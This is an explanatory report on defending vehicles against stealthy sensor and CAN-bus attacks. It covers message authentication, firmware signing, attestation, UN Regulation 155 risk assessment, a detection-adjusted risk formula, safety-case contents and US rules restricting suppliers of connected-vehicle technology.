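In November 2026, ud din and Ahmed still described CAN as lacking message authentication and integrity protection, because these take computing power and bandwidth is limited. They apply this assumption to legacy and remotely accessible networks, so it doesn't establish how many new cars add their own protection. Thieves exploited the gap in a 2021 Toyota RAV4 by sending forged key messages, so it has affected recent models. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (Pham and Xiong, 2020) reviewed 184 papers and found no strong connection between academic defences and what industry had implemented,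 though that finding is now six years old. An assessor should ask the manufacturer which messages in the vehicle carry an authentication tag, and what each receiver does when the tag is wrong.

Older vehicles are hard to upgrade. Their computers may be too slow to check every message or have no safe place to store keys. The sender and all receivers also have to change together, since a computer that still accepts untagged messages remains open to forged messages.

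### When the sensor signs false data

Neither authentication nor encryption helps if malicious code changes the data before the sensor calculates the tag. Preventing this requires protecting the sensor's own hardware and software.

With signed firmware, the manufacturer signs each software version with a private key, and the sensor installs only versions with a valid signature. This blocks updates from outsiders, but not malicious code that someone inside the supplier adds before signing, or code that an attacker signs with a stolen key. The sensor should also refuse older versions, because their signatures are still valid but the software has known flaws.

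Secure start-up repeats the check whenever the sensor is switched on. A small program in unchangeable memory verifies the next program before running it, and that program verifies the one after. An attacker who exploits a flaw while the sensor is running can still put malicious code into its working memory. Restarting removes that code, so the attacker has to break in again for each drive. This hinders an attack spread over many drives, but not one that lasts 30 seconds.

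Remote attestation lets another computer check what software the sensor has loaded. The computer sends a new random number, and protected hardware in the sensor returns it with a fingerprint of the software, signed with a key that ordinary software can't read. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. The fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't prove it harmless, so approved software with a hidden backdoor passes the check. Code that enters memory after the fingerprint is taken may also go unnoticed.

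These checks are unreliable if the attacker built the malicious function into the chip that performs them. To address that case, inspectors can examine the supplier's code, compare the delivered software with it and take sample sensors apart. However, sampling can easily miss rare alterations. If one sensor in a thousand has been altered, inspecting 100 gives only about a 10% chance of finding an altered one, and a 95% chance requires inspecting about 3,000. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered sensor they examine, which is optimistic if the malicious code is dormant.

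An uncompromised sensor can still sign false data, because a laser pulse or a forged satellite signal can falsify its input before it takes a measurement. Authentication inside the vehicle therefore doesn't replace an independent measurement.

| Measure | Attacker resource it removes or weakens | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical watermark | Disclosure: old recordings lose their value | Add an error to live readings, or read the watermark |
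| Parameter variation | Model knowledge: an exact model goes out of date | Learn the new response, or add an error to live readings |
| Message authentication | Disruption: changing messages in transit | Read or block messages, or falsify data before the tag |
| Encryption | Disclosure: reading messages in transit | Read data inside a compromised sensor or computer |
| Signed firmware | Disruption: installing unapproved software | Use a stolen key, a corrupt supplier or a flaw in approved software |
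| Secure start-up | Disruption: keeping altered software after a restart | Break in again while the sensor is running |
| Remote attestation | Disruption: running unapproved software unnoticed | Hide in approved software, in the chip or in memory after the check |
| Supply-chain inspection | Disclosure and disruption: access built in before delivery | Escape the sample, or stay dormant during the inspection |

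## Rating the remaining risk and showing the evidence

No combination of these defences stops every slow attack, so a manufacturer has to decide which of the remaining attacks to address first. Where UN Regulation 155 applies, the manufacturer also has to convince an approval authority that it has dealt with them well enough to sell the vehicle.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) is the current text and covers motorcycles, cars, lorries and trailers with at least one electronic control unit. The regulation has been mandatory in the EU since July 2024, according to driftsys' *UN-R155*.

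A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and a separate approval for each vehicle type. For each type it must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, add proportionate protection and test that the protection works. The assessment must consider the threats listed in an annex, which include malicious CAN messages, interception between two devices, false satellite signals, tampering with a sensor's data, and supplied parts designed to enable an attack.

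The annex uses stronger wording for some defences than for others. Where the risk is relevant, the vehicle "shall" verify that the messages it receives are authentic. Measures to detect malicious CAN messages "should be considered". The annex says only that comparing data from different sources, the main defence against a compromised sensor, "could" help.

The authority also tests a vehicle, but only to confirm that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. It tests a sample of those measures and concentrates on risks that the assessment rated high. If the manufacturer rates a slow attack as low risk, people outside the company might never test it.

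The regulation does not prescribe a rating method. It mentions ISO/SAE 21434, the industry standard for cybersecurity engineering, only as an example of what an authority's staff should know. The UN's guidance on the regulation also refers to the standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an index of vehicle rules, regulators updated this guidance in June 2022 to match the standard's final version.

China's own mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, took effect in January 2026. In May 2026, two Chinese bodies sent the UN working party a report on the country's vehicle data security standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

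### Impact and feasibility

The threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434 rates an attack's impact, from negligible to severe, and its feasibility, from very low to high. Together these give a risk value from 1 to 5. One way to rate feasibility is to add up points for the effort an attack takes, so a low total means an easy attack.

Ud din and Ahmed scored the two stealthy attackers from their lane-keeping experiment in this way:

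| Factor | Attacker with recordings only | Attacker with the full design |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 8 points | 21 points |
| Feasibility | High | Low |

The "item" is the vehicle function under assessment, and the window of opportunity describes how easily the attacker can access it. Both attacks pushed the car about 1.25 m off its path, which counts as severe. The standard calculation gives a risk of 5 for the first attacker and 3 for the second.

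Only 7 points of the 13-point gap between the two scores come from the need for confidential design knowledge, although the study attributes the whole gap to it. The other 6 come from assuming that the informed attacker also needs more time and skill. With equal time and skill, that attacker would score 15, which is a medium rating. The standard's bands are high up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19 and low from 20 to 24.

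The high rating for the other attacker is also open to challenge. Fitting a formula to recordings is routine, but getting between the sensor and the steering computer may not be. If that took an expert a month, the total would be 14, which is just enough for a medium rating and a risk of 4. An assessor should record the reason for each score and check whether a small change would alter the result.

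Some evidence from outside the car industry supports giving secrecy little weight. On their hydraulic test rig, Chebolu and colleagues compared attackers who knew the target's models with attackers who had trained substitutes, some on only a tenth of the data. The informed attackers caused a median harm of 0.155 on a standardised scale. Those with substitutes of the same type caused between 0.058 and 0.156.

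### Five attacks with the same top score

The standard calculation gave the attack based on recordings a risk of 5. It gave the same score to four attacks that the monitors detected easily: withholding the signal, sending random values, replaying old data and freezing the signal. All five attacks are rated severe for impact and high for feasibility, and neither rating takes detection into account.

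One of the four only just reached the "severe" rating. Withholding the signal put the car outside its lane for 1.02 seconds, and the study rates anything under one second as "major".

To separate the five, ud din and Ahmed add a factor to an example formula in the standard:

> *R* = 1 + *I* × *F* × *E*

*I* is 2 for a severe impact, and *F* is 2 for high feasibility and 1 for low. *E* is the share of attacked readings that the best monitor misses. The best monitor missed about 98% of the readings in the attack based on recordings, so the attack's risk is 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.98, or about 4.9.

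| Attack | Standard risk | Readings missed by the best monitor | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on recordings only | 5 | 98% | 4.91 |
| Based on full design knowledge | 3 | 98% | 2.96 |
| Signal frozen | 5 | 34% | 2.35 |
| Replayed recording | 5 | 21% | 1.83 |
| Random values | 5 | 0% | 1.01 |
| Signal withheld | 5 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Extra noise | 1 | 68% | 1.00 |

The new order is more sensible than a five-way tie. The numbers are much less reliable than the order, because *E* leaves out when the alarms happen.

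The best monitor missed 34% of the readings in the frozen-signal attack. If the missed readings were scattered through the attack, the first alarm came within milliseconds, early enough to be useful. If they were the first 3.3 seconds, the alarm came far too late, because the car was outside its lane for all but about 0.6 seconds of the attack. The formula gives 2.35 in both cases.

The formula also gives slow attacks nearly the same risk rating even when one is easier to detect than another. In the earlier drift example, a single-reading alarm misses 98% of readings when the shift is half a standard deviation and 99% when it is a tenth of one. With severe impact and high feasibility, the adjusted risks are 4.92 and 4.96. A signed cumulative sum can catch the larger shift before the car leaves its lane, but not the smaller one.

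The result depends heavily on which monitors the assessor includes. If the car had only the residual monitor, the adjusted risk would rise from 1.83 to 4.68 for the replay, from 2.35 to 4.82 for the frozen signal, and from 1.00 to 4.99 for the withheld signal. An assessor should count only monitors that are installed and switched on in the production vehicle. Adding a monitor that nobody tried, such as a comparison with lane markings, might lower the 4.91.

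Finally, the formula treats detection as if it prevented the harm. The withheld signal gets the lowest possible risk because an alarm detected it immediately. The simulated car still left its lane, however, because the simulation included no response to alarms. In the attack based on recordings, even a perfect alarm would have had to trigger a safe response within about 0.4 seconds, before the car left its lane.

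A better factor would be the share of attacked test runs in which the vehicle comes to harm before it has responded safely, with the false-alarm rate held at a level the operator can tolerate. The number of runs then limits how low the score can go. After 30 runs without harm, the assessor could claim a risk of about 1.4, but not 1.0, for a severe and highly feasible attack, because 30 such runs rule out only harm rates above about 10%. The assessor should keep the standard score next to the adjusted one, because a software update that disables an alarm brings back the original risk.

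### Deciding what to test first

The detection-adjusted formula needs a finished attack and measured alarm rates. A vehicle has far more combinations of sensors and driving decisions than anyone can attack one by one, so the assessor also needs a way to choose among them. Chebolu and colleagues' October 2026 method does this with a score they call the visibility margin:

> margin = least evidence the alarm must receive ÷ harm to the decision

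Suppose an attacker could move a car by falsifying either its heading or its lateral offset. If moving the car one metre changes the alarm's input by 2 units when the attacker falsifies the heading and by 0.2 when they falsify the offset, the margins are 2 and 0.2. The assessor should test the offset first because its margin is smaller. A margin of zero means that a small harmful change does not change the alarm's input.

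The margin depends on the decision as well as on the sensors. On the hydraulic rig, the same temperature and vibration sensors fed four diagnoses under the same alarm, and the margin for the best-protected diagnosis was more than 400 times that for the worst-protected one. A statement that an alarm "covers" a sensor therefore means little unless it names the decision that relies on that sensor.

Calculating one margin takes about 85 microseconds, roughly a seventieth of the time needed to search for one attack. After 50 checks, testing cases in order of margin had found a median of 13 real failures, compared with 6 in random order and 4 when the researchers started with the cases closest to the alarm threshold. But a simpler ranking, by how strongly the data affect the decision, also found 13. The margin mainly adds an explanation, because it shows which changes the alarm barely responds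 to.

The margin is not a risk rating. Across different operating states and attacks, it had almost no correlation with the harm done (−0.075), and Chebolu and colleagues advise against reading it as a probability of failure. It also doesn't account for how hard it is to reach the sensors, which the feasibility points measure. Assessors can best combine the two methods by using the margin to choose the tests, then using the test results to inform the rating.

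Slow attacks pose a further problem because the researchers have not tested the method on attacks that change over time, and a drift does almost no harm in any single reading. Engineers could try treating a whole stretch of driving as one case and counting the accumulated displacement as the harm.

### What a safety case should contain

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. For slow attacks, a convincing one needs at least the following:

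1. A description of each attacker, stating what they can know, read and change, and which facts about the vehicle rule out stronger attackers. It should name the software version it applies to.
2. Curves of the largest undetected damage against the time between false alarms, calculated from residuals recorded on the vehicle and compared with the room it has in its lane.
3. Tests of the complete vehicle in whole scenes, with and without the attack. They should count real objects that the vehicle missed as well as needless braking, and continue until the vehicle is safe.
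4. Attacks by independent testers who know how the alarms work and can adjust the attack after each failure. The report should include every attempt, not only the final one.
5. A plan for monitoring vehicles after sale, with the data each vehicle will record and the findings that would reopen the assessment.

Current practice is least likely to supply the fourth item. Regulation 155 lets an authority test together with the manufacturer, and checking that a documented alarm exists is much easier than trying to evade it. In the published experiments, too, the same researchers usually chose both the attacks and the alarms. An outside team paid by the manufacturer could still produce useful results, if the manufacturer can't choose which results to publish or pass on to the authority.

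Regulation 155 is stronger on the fifth item. It requires continual monitoring that includes vehicles already on the road, and data that investigators can use to analyse an attack afterwards. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report what it found and confirm that its protections still work. To meet these requirements for slow attacks, the manufacturer needs each car's average signed residual per drive as well as a count of alarms. It has to respect the owner's privacy when collecting these averages.

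Some responsibilities remain unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked in May 2026 what legal basis the duties have after production ends, and what happens if a manufacturer closes. The UK has pointed out that robotaxi operators are customers, not suppliers, so the regulation doesn't cover how a manufacturer should manage the risk of attacks through them.

### US limits on suppliers

It is hard to prove that a sensor contains no hidden malicious function. For some car technology, the US instead restricts who may supply it. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in effect since March 2025, covers technology linked to China or Russia. According to BIS, the restrictions on connectivity and automated-driving software start with model year 2027. Those on imported connectivity hardware start with model year 2030, or in January 2029 for parts without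 a model year. The rule applies only to passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), but BIS has said it intends to write another for trucks and buses.

The rule does little against an attacker inside a LiDAR. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns* explains that the rule's definition of connectivity systems leaves out LiDAR, radar, cameras and satellite navigation. The hardware ban therefore doesn't cover the Chinese LiDARs that a US government laboratory is reportedly testing.

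A supplier's nationality is also a crude measure of security. Engadget's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* reports that Polestar can't sell new models in the US from 2027, while Volvo, which has the same Chinese owner, received an authorisation. Nobody has clearly explained why the two companies were treated differently.

Congress may soon go further. In early December 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, and the House could vote on it the week of 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026), the latest House text would add Iran and North Korea to the list of countries and ban whole vehicles starting in January 2027. The restrictions would expire after 15 years unless the Commerce Department certified that they were still needed.

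The bill would make the Commerce Department examine the security risks of Chinese LiDAR but would not ban it outright, according to Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA's support for Connected Vehicle bill* (2026). An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed a ban on LiDAR from foreign adversaries, with a five-year grace period for equipment already in use. Even with such a ban, an attacker could still compromise a permitted supplier or its software updates.
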